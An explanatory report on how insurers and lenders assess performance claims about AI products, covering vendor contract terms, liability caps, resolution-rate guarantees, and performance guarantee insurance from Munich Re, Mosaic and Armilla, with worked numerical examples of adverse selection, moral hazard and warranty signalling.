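# How insurers and lenders check performance claims about AI products

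## Who bears the loss when an AI product underperforms

Companies that sell AI products make performance claims about how accurate the products are, how often they fail, how well they withstand attacks and how much of a job they take over. These claims matter most to customers, but insurers and lenders also risk money on them. An insurer that covers an AI product has to pay when the product fails in a way the policy names. A lender that finances an AI company may not get its money back if the product disappoints and customers leave. Both investigate before they commit, which is called due diligence. This is part of underwriting, the process of deciding whether to take the risk, on what terms and at what price.

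Insurers and lenders began checking performance claims about AI products only recently. Munich Re, a German reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), says it pioneered insurance against AI errors in 2018, and most competing policies appeared in 2025 and 2026. The checks include reviews of the seller's contracts, questionnaires, statistical tests, staged attacks, monitoring after the deal and conditions in a loan agreement. A firm's choice of checks depends a good deal on which failures would cost it money.

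### One product and its contracts

Suppose a company sells an online retailer a customer-service chatbot that can issue refunds. It charges $240,000 a year and advertises the chatbot as "95% accurate". The chatbot handles 600,000 conversations a year, so the retailer presumably expected 30,000 bad ones when it bought the product. In use, the chatbot gets only 90% right, which means another 30,000 bad conversations. If each costs the retailer $5 in staff time and goodwill refunds, the shortfall costs it $150,000 a year.

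Under many AI contracts, the retailer bears the loss. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that AI vendors typically cap their liability at 12 months of fees and give no performance warranty, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. A warranty is a contractual promise about the product with a stated remedy. Without one, a wrong answer may not breach the contract, and the cap limits what the retailer could recover on other grounds. The seller has the same problem with its own supplier. Its agent runs on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that it rents from a company such as OpenAI, whose standard terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the seller pays $40,000 a year for the model, it can recover at most $40,000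 under such terms, however many retailers complain.

Suppose the seller did give a warranty, promising to cover the cost of any shortfall below 95%. The seller then owes the $150,000. It can pass that debt on if it has bought performance guarantee insurance, which pays when an AI system misses a measured target agreed in advance. Munich Re markets its aiSure product to AI vendors as backing for this sort of warranty. If the insurer has a reinsurer that takes 60% of each loss, the reinsurer pays $90,000 and the insurer pays $60,000. A bank that has lent the seller $3 million pays none of this. But if twenty retailers have the same complaint and the seller bought no insurance, the seller owes them $3 million, as much as the loan, and may be unable to repay the bank.

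An AI product can also cause losses by harming someone who then has a legal claim. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honor it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this legal liability from first-party loss, which is damage to the policyholder's own systems, data, operations or reputation. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells AI insurance and would gain from a bigger market for it. If the retailer's agent tells a shopper with a nut allergy that a cake is safe, the shopper may sue the retailer, and the retailer may seek compensation from the agent's seller. Each would turn to its liability insurance, which pays when the policyholder is legally responsible for harm to someone else. The performance guarantee would pay nothing if the agent had still been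 95% accurate over the year.

Which policy covers a loss also depends on the cause. Chubb's buyer's guide, *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, classifies a chatbot's leak of personal information as a cyber loss, while wrong advice from a chatbot may fall under errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers faulty professional or technical work. The law firm Fenwick makes a similar distinction. Both are describing older policies, most of which don't mention AI, and insurers have begun to exclude AI from them. A single incident can easily involve both kinds of loss, and the insurer Chaucer and the specialist firm Armilla now sell a combined product with preset rules for splitting a loss among cyber, technology and AI coverage (Araullo, 2026, *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*).

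### The insurance on sale in late 2026

Dedicated AI insurance is still a tiny business. AIUC, which offers the largest standalone limit at $50 million per policyholder, sells a safety standard, audits and liability coverage together (Fortune, 2025). ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, says it was the first company to go live with a policy backed by that standard. Armilla AI (2026), which writes policies with capital from the Lloyd's of London market, offers up to $25 million. Mosaic and Munich Re together cover AI vendors for up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). Testudo, a Lloyd's-backed startup, insures against generative AI liability (Ross, 2026, S&P Global). Cowbell will sell a policy for US businesses that deploy AI agents from January 1, 2027 (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Cowbell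 to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*). Other insurers have added AI clauses to existing policies. Beazley, for example, has added clauses for voluntary shutdowns and regulatory penalties (Recamara, 2026, *Beazley launches cover for AI shutdowns, regulatory penalties*). OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of coverage for its own risks, which CSIS compares with multibillion-dollar claims. The $750 million facility reported by Insurance Times is for building data centers, not for product performance. The software vendor ScienceSoft estimates that AI insurance premiums totaled roughly $40 million in 2024 and projects $4.8 billion by 2032, about 0.34% of commercial property and casualty premiums. Recamara (2026), in *Why one IT consultancy thinks AI insurance stays a niche through 2028*, warns that ScienceSoft sells underwriting systems to insurers. Deloitte had already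 projected $4.7 billion for the same year, so the two forecasts may not be independent.

### Four kinds of claim

"95% accurate" describes an AI agent's average performance. A buyer may also take it to mean that the agent will not do anything disastrous, that nobody can trick it, and that it will save money, but each of those claims needs separate evidence.

Suppose the insurer replays 1,000 past conversations and the agent handles 950 correctly. That is decent evidence of the agent's average performance, accurate to within about one and a half percentage points. But suppose the agent also gives dangerous advice once in every 50,000 conversations. At this retailer that happens about twelve times a year, yet a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 2% chance of containing even one case. The test is sound, but it is far too small to measure the risk of the failure that would produce a lawsuit.

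The average and the worst case can move in opposite directions. Trout and colleagues present an AIUC analysis in which the number of incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, while the largest losses from a single incident appeared to be growing. They say the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. The size of the losses is also hard to establish. CSIS groups cases too loosely when it attributes losses from 812 Canadian dollars to $1.5 billion to the same failure, an AI system that confidently generates falsehoods. The $1.5 billion was Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books used in training, and in another of the cases, fraudsters used a deepfake to take $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. Air Canada's loss of 812 Canadian dollars and a $110 million defamation claim against Google over its AI search summaries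 do fit the description. Those two amounts are still about five orders of magnitude apart, although the Google figure is a demand and not a payment.

Security is different again because an attacker chooses the input. Few people in a sample of ordinary shoppers will try to talk the agent into a fraudulent refund, but someone who finds a phrasing that works can use it a thousand times in an afternoon. The failure rate on ordinary traffic is therefore close to useless as a guide to security. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' models. The models were similar in capability and age, so a buyer comparing them on capability alone would have missed that the results differed dramatically, apparently because the companies had built different safeguards.

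The figure in a commercial claim such as "resolves 70% of inquiries without a human" depends on the shoppers, the retailer's catalog and whether the staff trust the agent enough to stop checking its work. A seller can also raise the figure by making a human harder to reach, which probably makes the answers worse. Munich Re's page for AI vendors uses the phrase "guaranteeing ROI" (return on investment), but it describes the insurance as covering unexpected errors in a model's performance, and an agent can meet its error target without saving the retailer any money.

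### What the insurer cannot see

The seller knows more about its agent than any insurer does. Economists call this information asymmetry, and CSIS credits George Akerlof, Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz with working out its consequences for insurance in the 1970s. For example, a policy might pay $100,000 if the agent misses its accuracy target over the year. The seller estimates from its own logs that the chance of a miss is 25%. The insurer, which has only the brochure, guesses 5%. Ignoring overheads and profit, it charges $5,000 for a policy that will pay out $25,000 on average.

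Insurers do seem to know little about how their policyholders use AI. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in 2025 and concluded, as quoted by CSIS, that "insurers are remote to insureds' use of AI" and collect little data on it. Trout and colleagues point out that nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters surveyed thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses told Deloitte they had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because "mature" is a higher standard than "adequate".

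Adverse selection occurs when the worst risks buy the most coverage because the insurer cannot tell them apart from the rest. Trout and colleagues give the example of two voice agents that both handle financial advice and look alike from outside, though only one has strong output filters and human oversight. In a hypothetical group of 100 sellers who want the $100,000 policy, 50 have a 5% chance of a miss and 50 have a 25% chance. The insurer cannot tell which are which, so it charges everyone the average expected cost of $15,000. The careful sellers expect to lose only $5,000 a year and would pay perhaps $8,000 for coverage, so they drop out. The insurer now collects $15,000 from each remaining seller but expects to pay out $25,000, so it has to raise the price. A test that reliably separated the two groups would bring the careful sellers back, but only if it added less than $3,000 to the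 price of each policy, which is not much money for a serious technical audit.

CSIS interprets insurers' retreat from AI as an example of this theory, which may well explain part of it. But the same paper gives other reasons to withdraw, including the lack of a stable loss history and the danger that one model fails everywhere at once. The retreat would look much the same whichever of these causes was behind it.

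Moral hazard arises after the policy is sold, because a policyholder has less reason to prevent a loss that someone else bears. Suppose a miss costs a seller $100,000, and paying people $12,000 a year to review the agent's riskiest answers cuts the chance of a miss from 25% to 5%. An uninsured seller should pay for the reviewers, since they save it $20,000 on average. A fully insured seller saves nothing, leaving aside its reputation and next year's premium, so it drops them. The insurer can make the seller bear the first part of any loss, but here that part has to exceed $60,000 before the reviewers are worth paying for, and a policy that covers less than $40,000 of a $100,000 loss is not very attractive. The insurer can instead check during the year that the reviewers are still there.

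### Which failures each party has reason to look for

The table takes one failure of each kind and follows it to the firms with money at stake.

| What goes wrong | Performance guarantee insurer | Liability or cyber insurer | Lender to the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is 90%, not 95% | Pays | Usually pays nothing, since few shoppers sue over a poor answer | Loses only if warranty payments or cancellations drain the seller |
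| One dangerous answer injures a shopper | Pays nothing; the average barely moves | Pays defense costs and damages | Loses only if the damages exceed the insurance and sink the seller |
| An attacker extracts customer data | Normally pays nothing | Pays for the breach | Loses only if the seller cannot absorb what is uninsured |
| The agent automates 30% of inquiries, not 70% | Pays nothing, unless the agreed target was the automation rate | Pays nothing | Loses if customers cancel and revenue falls |

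A performance guarantee insurer therefore wants a good estimate of the average. Munich Re describes its product as suited to frequent, low-severity events, and the Mosaic version pays when a system misses its accuracy target rather than after a cyberattack or outage, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. A liability insurer has much less use for that estimate. Testudo's chief executive told Ross that the company can quote a price within an hour from high-level facts about the base model, the application and the business. Those facts may be enough for liability cover, because who gets sued may depend more on the kind of use than on a two-point difference in accuracy. The company also scans US litigation data to see where liability is arising. Cowbell's risk is harder to assess because the "AI Incident" that triggers its policy can be an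 inaccurate output, a manipulated agent or model drift (a change in performance over time), and no single test covers all of those. A reinsurer, which holds slices of many policies, needs to know how many of the insured products run on the same foundation model.

Unlike a liability insurer, a lender can lose money on an AI product that never leads to a claim. Suppose the seller has twenty retailers paying $240,000 each, or $4.8 million a year, and spends $3 million a year on running costs and $900,000 on loan payments. A data leak brings $2 million in claims, all covered by the seller's insurance. If the retailers stay, the bank gets every payment on time, so it had no financial reason to look for the flaw. Now suppose that in another year nothing leaks and nobody sues, but the seller's AI agent automates 30% of inquiries when the sales team promised 70%, and half the retailers decline to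 renew. Revenue falls to $2.4 million, which is less than the running costs, and the bank may lose most of its loan even though the liability insurer pays nothing.

This is a reason to expect lenders to study renewals and cash, to add covenants (continuing promises by the borrower in the loan agreement), and to leave safety to others. Safety would matter more to the lender if a leak were bad enough to drive the retailers away, or if the loan required the borrower to carry insurance. Trout and colleagues note that financiers will not lease aircraft to airlines without insurance, and a bank could ask the same of an AI company. The bank would still have to check the automation rate itself.

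## What sellers of AI promise in their contracts

The easiest way to check a performance claim is to compare it with the seller's contract. If a company advertises a chatbot as "95% accurate", an insurer or a bank can read the contract before testing anything to see how far the company guarantees that figure. The big suppliers of foundation models guarantee very little. They will defend a customer against a copyright suit, and some commit to keeping a service running, but they don't promise that the output is right.

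### Accuracy, copyright and uptime

Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic provides its models and their output "as is" and expressly disclaims any warranty that either is accurate, complete or free of errors. The customer must judge whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first, and must tell its own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. If the retailer's refund chatbot runs on an Anthropic model, its seller has agreed to give that warning about a product described as "95% accurate".

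OpenAI promised slightly more in the May 2025 version of its services agreement, warranting that the services "will conform in all material respects with the Documentation". This warranty covers only what the documentation describes. If a technical guide describes an interface that takes in a question and returns an answer, a wrong answer still conforms to it, and a percentage from a sales presentation probably doesn't count as documentation. OpenAI also disclaims any guarantee of accuracy in the same agreement. The version dated January 1, 2026 still limited liability to 12 months of fees when ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, last captured it in October 2026.

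Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that model output is "probabilistic" and makes customers responsible for what they decide or do based on it. Agents add to that responsibility because they take actions as well as answer questions. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users of its agentic features responsible for the agents' actions, including purchases, and require users to supervise them.

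AI suppliers accept much more liability for copyright claims than for wrong answers. Anthropic and OpenAI both give paying customers an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's legal losses, against claims that output infringes intellectual property, and neither applies its usual liability cap to that promise. AWS also leaves its indemnity uncapped, according to ConductAtlas. Google Cloud offers one indemnity for output and another for its use of training data. If the chatbot gives wrong answers, its seller can recover from the model supplier no more than the $40,000 it pays in annual model fees, and probably nothing, because the supplier never promised correct answers. If a publisher wins $2 million over a passage that the chatbot copied, the supplier may owe all of it.

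A vendor that promises to cover infringement claims over its AI's output may not have to pay, because the list of exclusions is long. OpenAI won't pay if the customer switched off or ignored its filters, altered the output, or should have known that the output was likely to infringe. Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* reproduces Google wording with similar exclusions. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires customers who can configure a product's safety systems to put specified safeguards in place to keep their protection, and SAMexpert reports that an August 2026 change extends this duty to customers who never change the default settings. Like an insurer's conditions, these terms guard against moral hazard by making the vendor bear the loss only if the customer takes care.

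Coverage also depends on which product the customer bought. OpenAI excludes anything in beta. Google Cloud names the services it covers, and AWS added three services to its list in August 2026, as ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows. An insurer that counts on recovering money from a model supplier therefore has to know which service the seller uses and how the seller has set it up.

OpenAI's customers must in turn indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the applications they build, and the cap doesn't limit that obligation either. So if a shopper with a nut allergy sues OpenAI over the chatbot's advice about a cake, the chatbot's seller may have to pay for OpenAI's defense. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), a study of the terms for AI coding tools, found comparable clauses at Replit, Cursor and JetBrains. The JetBrains clause also covers claims about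 the output of JetBrains' own tool.

The copyright promise may also not cover the final buyer. IPsoft, which sells business software with AI features, excludes claims about output from its intellectual property indemnity and doesn't guarantee accuracy. A retailer with a contract like that has no direct protection on either point, even if the model supplier has promised to defend IPsoft.

Uptime is the only aspect of performance for which a supplier will commit to a number. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) commits the company to "commercially reasonable efforts" to meet a monthly uptime percentage in each region for Bedrock, its service for running foundation models. AWS can measure uptime from its own logs, and it means the same thing for every customer, whereas accuracy depends on each customer's questions, data and idea of a good answer. A chatbot that replies to every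 message but gets 10% of its answers wrong has perfect uptime, so the commitment doesn't help anyone assess accuracy.

Copyright risk is probably easier for a supplier to accept than the risk of wrong answers, because the supplier chose the training data and would often have to defend that choice in court anyway. Wrong answers are also far more common, and customers are partly responsible for many of them.

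### How common these terms are

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) compared the terms of six generative AI services as they stood on November 6, 2025. None described the quality of the service or gave any assurance about it, and all disclaimed warranties. All six also reserved the right to change the service without notice, so the product may change after a buyer tests it. The sample is small, and the study covered standard terms, which large business customers may be able to negotiate.

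Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* makes a broader comparison, using data from the contract-rating company TermScout. Only 17% of the AI contracts warranted that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of contracts for software services generally. Only 33% of the AI contracts gave an indemnity for intellectual property claims, and 88% capped the vendor's liability, compared with 81% for software services. Mack doesn't give a date or the number of AI contracts, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

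The liability cap is also standard in other software contracts. Common Paper, a contract-software company, found in its 2026 benchmark that 99% of software service agreements set a cap as a multiple of fees, and that 96% set it at one times the fees. An underwriter can therefore infer little from a cap of that size. The missing documentation warranty is more informative if Mack's figures are right, because ordinary software companies give that warranty more than twice as often as AI sellers do.

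According to Mack, vendors argue that rigid warranties are hard to enforce because AI is probabilistic. That is a good reason not to promise that every answer will be right, but a much weaker reason not to promise an average. A seller can promise that 95% of answers over a year will be right without knowing which ones will be wrong. The harder problem is agreeing on what counts as a right answer and who counts them.

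### Guarantees tied to results

A few sellers of customer-service agents do promise a result. The best known is probably Intercom, which sells an agent called Fin and makes two offers under one name.

The first kind of promise is a refund. Under Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025), a new customer that uses Fin in at least 250 paid conversations can ask for its money back within 90 days, without having to show that Fin missed any target. Intercom refunds only what the customer spent on Fin, up to $1 million. It advertises the offer as "no questions asked", but it can refuse a request it thinks is in bad faith and can withdraw the offer at any time. Fin costs $0.99 per resolved conversation, so a customer that used Fin in the minimum 250 conversations and had 76% of them resolved would get back roughly $190. To reach the $1 million cap, a customer would need more than a million resolutions in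 90 days.

The second offer is much closer to a performance warranty. In *The Fin Million Dollar Guarantee*, Intercom promises to pay $1 million if Fin resolves less than 65% of a customer's conversations. Customers have to apply, and they need more than 250,000 conversations a month. At a 65% resolution rate, a customer of that size would have 162,500 resolutions a month and pay about $1.9 million a year at list price, so the $1 million equals about six months of fees. Intercom says Fin resolves over 2 million conversations a month. If that figure is current, a dozen customers of the minimum size would account for nearly all of it, so few of Fin's existing customers can be big enough to qualify.

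Intercom says Fin's average resolution rate is 76%, which is 11 points above the 65% it guarantees. Some gap is reasonable because results vary by customer, and some will fall below the average. Lightspeed, a customer Intercom features, reports a rate of "up to 65%", which at most equals the guaranteed rate.

Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that its AI agent, Fin, resolves. According to Intercom's *Fin pricing*, a conversation is resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Silence for 24 hours after an answer is enough. Intercom acknowledges that this includes frustrated shoppers who give up, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person. Yet Intercom's *AI Resolution Rate* defines the measure as whether the problem was "genuinely solved" and criticizes rival measures for counting people who give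 up.

Suppose that, of 1,000 shoppers, 500 confirm that Fin helped, 300 ask for a person and 200 go quiet. Intercom counts the quiet shoppers as resolved, so the resolution rate is 70% and the guarantee doesn't pay. If half of the quiet shoppers had actually given up, the true rate is 60% and the guarantee should have paid. Intercom deducts a resolution if the shopper returns to the same conversation, but it's less clear what happens if the shopper telephones instead. A user raised this question on Intercom's forum in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026). On the public page for the $1 million offer, Intercom doesn't define the rate or state the measurement period, so a customer would want both in writing.

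Other vendors check the count with a language model, as Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* and Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* describe. This check should catch some of the shoppers who gave up, but the seller still runs the model. Richpanel's *Trust · Guarantee* promises a resolution rate of 50%, but here the dispute may be about why the rate fell short instead. Richpanel can deny a claim if it shows that the customer's actions, such as routing suitable conversations away from the AI, pushed the rate below the target.

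Charging per resolution puts some of the risk on the seller. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, an Intercom executive says that the company earns less if Fin underperforms. But Intercom loses only its $0.99 fee on a failed conversation, while a retailer using Fin may lose $5 in staff time and goodwill. The pricing also gives Intercom a reason to count conversations as resolved when they weren't, so a lender that treats billed resolutions as proof of automation would risk relying on an inflated count.

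### When a warranty is evidence of quality

A buyer can learn about a product's quality from its warranty, even if the warranty never pays out, because the promise costs more to a seller whose product fails often. Economists call such a promise a signal. Suppose a good product fails 2% of the time and a bad one 20%, and either seller gains $10,000 by convincing a buyer that its product is good. A warranty that pays $100,000 on failure costs the good seller $2,000 on average, leaving it $8,000 ahead. The same warranty costs the bad seller $20,000 on average, so it would lose $10,000. Only the good seller offers the warranty, so the buyer can tell the two apart without testing either product.

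This works only if the payout, W, is between $50,000 and $500,000. The good seller gains if 0.02 × W is less than $10,000, and the bad seller stays away if 0.20 × W is more than $10,000.

| Payout (W) | Average cost to the good seller | Average cost to the bad seller | Who gains by offering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $400 | $4,000 | Both |
| $50,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 | The good seller; the bad one breaks even |
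| $100,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 | The good seller |
| $500,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | Neither; the good one breaks even |
| $1,000,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 | Neither |

The range is wide because one product fails ten times as often as the other. If the bad product failed 3% of the time, W would have to be between about $333,000 and $500,000. A warranty is therefore much more useful for identifying a terrible product than for ranking two decent ones.

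Sellers also care about what they expect to pay, which may be much less than the warranty's stated amount. If a bad seller's product has a 20% chance of failing and exclusions defeat three claims out of four, the $100,000 warranty costs the seller only $5,000 on average, so it will still offer one. It will also offer one if it is nearly broke. A startup with $30,000 in the bank can't lose more than that, so a 20% chance of failure costs it at most $6,000 on average, whatever it has promised.

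An insurer can pay warranty claims when the seller can't, but its backing can also stop the warranty from signaling quality. Suppose there are three good sellers for every bad one, and an insurer that can't tell them apart backs everyone's $100,000 warranty for $6,500, the average expected payout. Both types pay $6,500 for something worth $10,000, so both offer the warranty and the buyer learns nothing from it. The buyer still gets paid if the product fails, which may be what it cares about most. Once buyers notice that both types offer the warranty, it is no longer worth $10,000 to anyone. It becomes a signal again only if the insurer charges each seller according to its own failure rate, which requires testing the product. Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* markets an insurer-backed warranty to AI vendors as a "third-party-backed signal", but how much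 it tells buyers about quality depends on how well the insurer checks the products.

Intercom's $1 million guarantee looks less impressive by this logic. Suppose customers' resolution rates follow a bell curve around Fin's 76% average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, a figure chosen only for illustration. About 14% of customers would fall below the 65% target, so each guarantee would have an expected cost of about $140,000, or less if Intercom turns away difficult applicants. A rival whose agent averaged 60% would miss the target with about 69% of customers and expect to pay $690,000 per guarantee. That would deter the rival if winning the customer were worth $500,000 to it, but not if it were worth $800,000, which is possible for a contract that brings in nearly $2 million a year.

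### What happened with cybersecurity warranties

Sellers of security products offered warranties before sellers of AI did. *Cyber-Warranties as a Quality Signal for Information Security Products* (Woods and Simpson) sets out the theory that a warranty could separate good security products from bad ones. *Cyber warranties* (Woods and Moore) then examines the terms of real warranties to see whether they could do this. There was good reason to hope so, because a warranty costs a vendor money only when its product fails, whereas certification costs money whether or not the product works.

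Woods and Moore found 15 warranties through a search engine. Ten covered only the repair or replacement of a defective product. The other five covered some of the consequences of an attack, with limits from $10,000 to $5 million. Four of those paid for costs such as notifying customers and hiring investigators, and one paid only for ransoms. None of the 15 covered regulatory fines or claims by third parties.

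The conditions narrowed the coverage further. Most vendors required "proper maintenance" or something similarly vague, which leaves plenty of room to argue after a breach. One backup provider excluded breaches caused by weak or stolen passwords. A company that reviewed source code paid only for attacks that used flaws already on a public list, which seems fair, since nobody can promise to find a flaw that no one knows about. A monitoring company covered only attacks by advanced persistent threats, skilled groups that stay hidden in a network for a long time. That condition is harder to defend because, as Woods and Moore point out, ordinary attacks should be easier to detect.

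Woods and Moore concluded that the warranties transferred too little risk to fix the market, but they didn't dismiss them as marketing tricks. The exclusions show a careful buyer what the product can't do, and a vendor is less likely to exaggerate a function that its warranty covers. The same seems true of AI. Intercom's pricing rules are more useful to an underwriter than its 76% average, because they show what counts toward that average. But Woods and Moore didn't study prices, so they couldn't tell whether vendors of weak products were passing the cost of the warranty on to customers.

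It is also unclear how often these warranties pay out. In 2022 the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike said that it had not paid any claims in the four years since it announced its breach warranty. Coalition, which sells cyber insurance that competes with such warranties, calls this proof that they are largely marketing. Woods was working at Coalition when he returned to the subject in *Lemons and Liability* (2023). Narrow terms could explain the lack of paid claims, but so could a product that stopped every attack. To tell which, an insurer would need to know how many customers with the warranty had suffered a breach.

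## Insurance that pays when a measured target is missed

If a company guarantees the accuracy of its AI product, its ordinary insurance may not cover what it owes when the product falls short. Technology E&O policies usually exclude liability that a company accepts only by contract, and Armilla's *AI Insurance* warns that many AI performance guarantees fall under this exclusion. Armilla sells an alternative, so it has reason to stress the problem. Performance guarantee insurance can cover this liability.

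Munich Re had few buyers for aiSure when it launched the product at the end of 2018, according to Banham (2022) in *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market*. By 2021, business had grown enough for the company to form a dedicated AI insurance team. Munich Re's *aiSure* page features clients whose software spots fraudulent purchases, detects earthquakes, values luxury goods and finds deforestation in satellite images. In most of these cases, somebody eventually learns whether the model was right, which makes the insurance much easier to write.

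### How aiSure works

Michael Berger, then head of Munich Re's AI insurance business, gave the fullest public account of the process to the research firm Emerj. Munich Re and the seller first agree on the uses for which the model is valid, and the guarantee doesn't cover any others. For the retailer's refund chatbot, the agreed scope might be questions in English about orders from the past year.

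They also need a metric, and a bad choice can make the guarantee nearly meaningless. For example, a fraud detection tool might promise to catch 98% of fraudulent transactions. A tool that blocked every purchase would catch 100%, so the guarantee also needs a limit on false alarms. Accurate totals can also hide large errors. NAFCU's *Say YES to more automotive loans!*, a presentation about an older insurance program for car loans, puts the program's accuracy at 99.2% because it expected 21,415 defaults and had 21,579. But if a model predicts 50 defaults in each of two groups of borrowers, and 10 people default in one group and 90 in the other, its total is exactly right even though it was badly wrong about both groups. A lender can sensibly insure the total, since that largely determines its losses, but the total is poor evidence that the model can tell good borrowers from bad ones.

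Munich Re then reviews how the seller built and tested the model. According to Berger, the review covers where the data came from, how people labeled it, whether the labeling stays consistent, and how the seller trains, tests, monitors and retrains the model. Munich Re brings in its own specialists, such as cybersecurity experts for a model that predicts malware. *Insuring AI*, a set of slides by Munich Re underwriter Prosiegel, adds stress tests and how performance varies over time and between subsets of the data. Checking subsets would matter for the chatbot, which may do well on delivery questions and badly on refunds.

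Most of the evidence still seems to come from the seller. Berger describes Munich Re as evaluating the seller's testing procedure, which is different from running a new test on data the seller has never seen. A review of the procedure could well reveal that the seller had tested the model on its training data, but it would be less likely to reveal that the seller had left its worst month out of the data it submitted.

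Munich Re sets the threshold by estimating how much the metric is likely to vary. Prosiegel describes the insured risk as errors "above expectation", so even an error-prone model can qualify if its error rate is predictable. Lucas's *AI makes mistakes?* reports that Michael von Gablenz, who now heads the business, told the Financial Times that Munich Re would cover error rates "from very low to high" and reflect them in the premium. A chatbot that gets 70% of its answers right could presumably be insured with a threshold of 68%. A buyer who knows only that Munich Re insures a product therefore knows little about its accuracy until they see the threshold.

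Once the policy starts, the seller records the model's predictions and obtains the actual outcomes. The payment grows with the shortfall. The retailer's chatbot handles 600,000 conversations a year and each bad one costs $5, so each percentage point of lost accuracy costs $30,000 a year. If the target is 95%, the policy would pay $150,000 for a result of 90% and $3,000 for 94.9%.

Berger presents this sliding payment as a guard against exaggerated failures, and it does help. If the policy instead paid a flat $150,000 for any miss, the seller of a chatbot that scored exactly 95% could collect the full sum by relabeling one correct answer as wrong. With the sliding payment, relabeling that answer gains only $5. But the seller holds both the predictions and the outcomes, so it could still gain $30,000 by relabeling 6,000 answers.

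### What Mosaic and Armilla sell

Mosaic's product, launched in February 2026, brings aiSure to a wider market. Mosaic's cyber underwriters sell it and Munich Re contributes technical expertise and analysis, according to Mixides. Mosaic sets a separate threshold for each risk, based on the model and what the vendor has guaranteed to its customer. Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, gave The Royal Gazette the examples of a property valuation model guaranteed to come within 10% of the sale price and an inspection system guaranteed to detect 95% of defects. Mosaic requires historical data comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes so it can judge whether the guaranteed level is realistic.

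Mosaic's policy can pay without anyone alleging negligence, according to *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage* (Souter, 2026). This matters because a chatbot can miss a 95% target even if its seller was careful. In *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?* (Weldon, 2025), Michael Giuliano of the risk firm McGill and Partners, commenting on Armilla's warranty, says that under a typical E&O policy the customer would have to sue the seller to reach the coverage.

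Munich Re calls this design "parametric-like". Parametric insurance pays according to a measurement, such as the magnitude of an earthquake, without a long investigation of the loss. A public agency with no stake in the payment usually measures the magnitude, but figures for an AI product's accuracy usually come from the records of the seller or the customer, who both have a stake.

Armilla appears to do more testing of its own. Armilla's *Private AI's PII Redaction Model* (2024) describes its assessment of Private AI's software for removing personal information from documents. Armilla tested the software on data from Private AI, external sources and its own collection. The main metric was the percentage of personal information that the software missed. Armilla announced that the software had exceeded every target but gave neither the targets nor the scores.

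One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) sets out the terms of Armilla's warranty. The customer pays 3% to 5% of the subscription fee for one year of coverage, up to the annual cost of the model, with no deductible. The retailer would pay $7,200 to $12,000 to protect its $240,000 fee. Armilla's assessment costs another $10,000 to $20,000, but one assessment can cover several customers buying the same model. If the chatbot misses an agreed metric, the retailer must first notify the seller and give it time to fix the problem.

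The main promise in the sample is that the vendor's services will meet the metrics in the assessment, but one of the exclusions limits the warranty to Armilla's own verification work. If the exclusion prevailed, a customer might have to show that Armilla's assessment was wrong, which is harder than showing that the chatbot missed its target. A buyer would want the final contract to settle which clause prevails.

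Armilla's liability policy instead pays when a third party brings a claim over an AI error. The advertised $25 million limit applies to everything a policyholder insures. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* gives a limit of $5 million for each model, so a company with a single AI product can't get the full $25 million.

| | Mosaic's product | Armilla's warranty, 2024 sample | Armilla's liability policy |
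|---|---|---|---|
| Who is insured | The AI vendor | The vendor's customer | A company that builds or uses AI |
| What makes it pay | Performance misses the threshold in the policy | Performance misses a metric in Armilla's assessment | A third party makes a claim over an AI error, subject to any agreed performance measure |
| What it pays for | What the vendor owes under its guarantee | The customer's reimbursement request | Damages, settlements and legal costs |
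| Maximum | €15 million | One year's cost of the model | $25 million in total, $5 million per model |

### A chatbot that gets worse

The liability policy Armilla launched would not pay out for an AI mistake alone, according to *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article reprinted by Armilla. The insurer also had to judge that the AI had performed below initial expectations. Armilla gave the example of a chatbot that provided correct information 95% of the time at first but only 85% later.

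At the retailer, this decline would mean 60,000 more bad conversations a year, which would cost it $300,000 in staff time and refunds. The liability policy wouldn't pay for that, because nobody has sued. If a shopper did sue over one of the bad answers, the policy could cover the claim. But if the chatbot had been 85% accurate from the start, the policy might not cover a claim over the same answer, because the chatbot would have been performing as expected.

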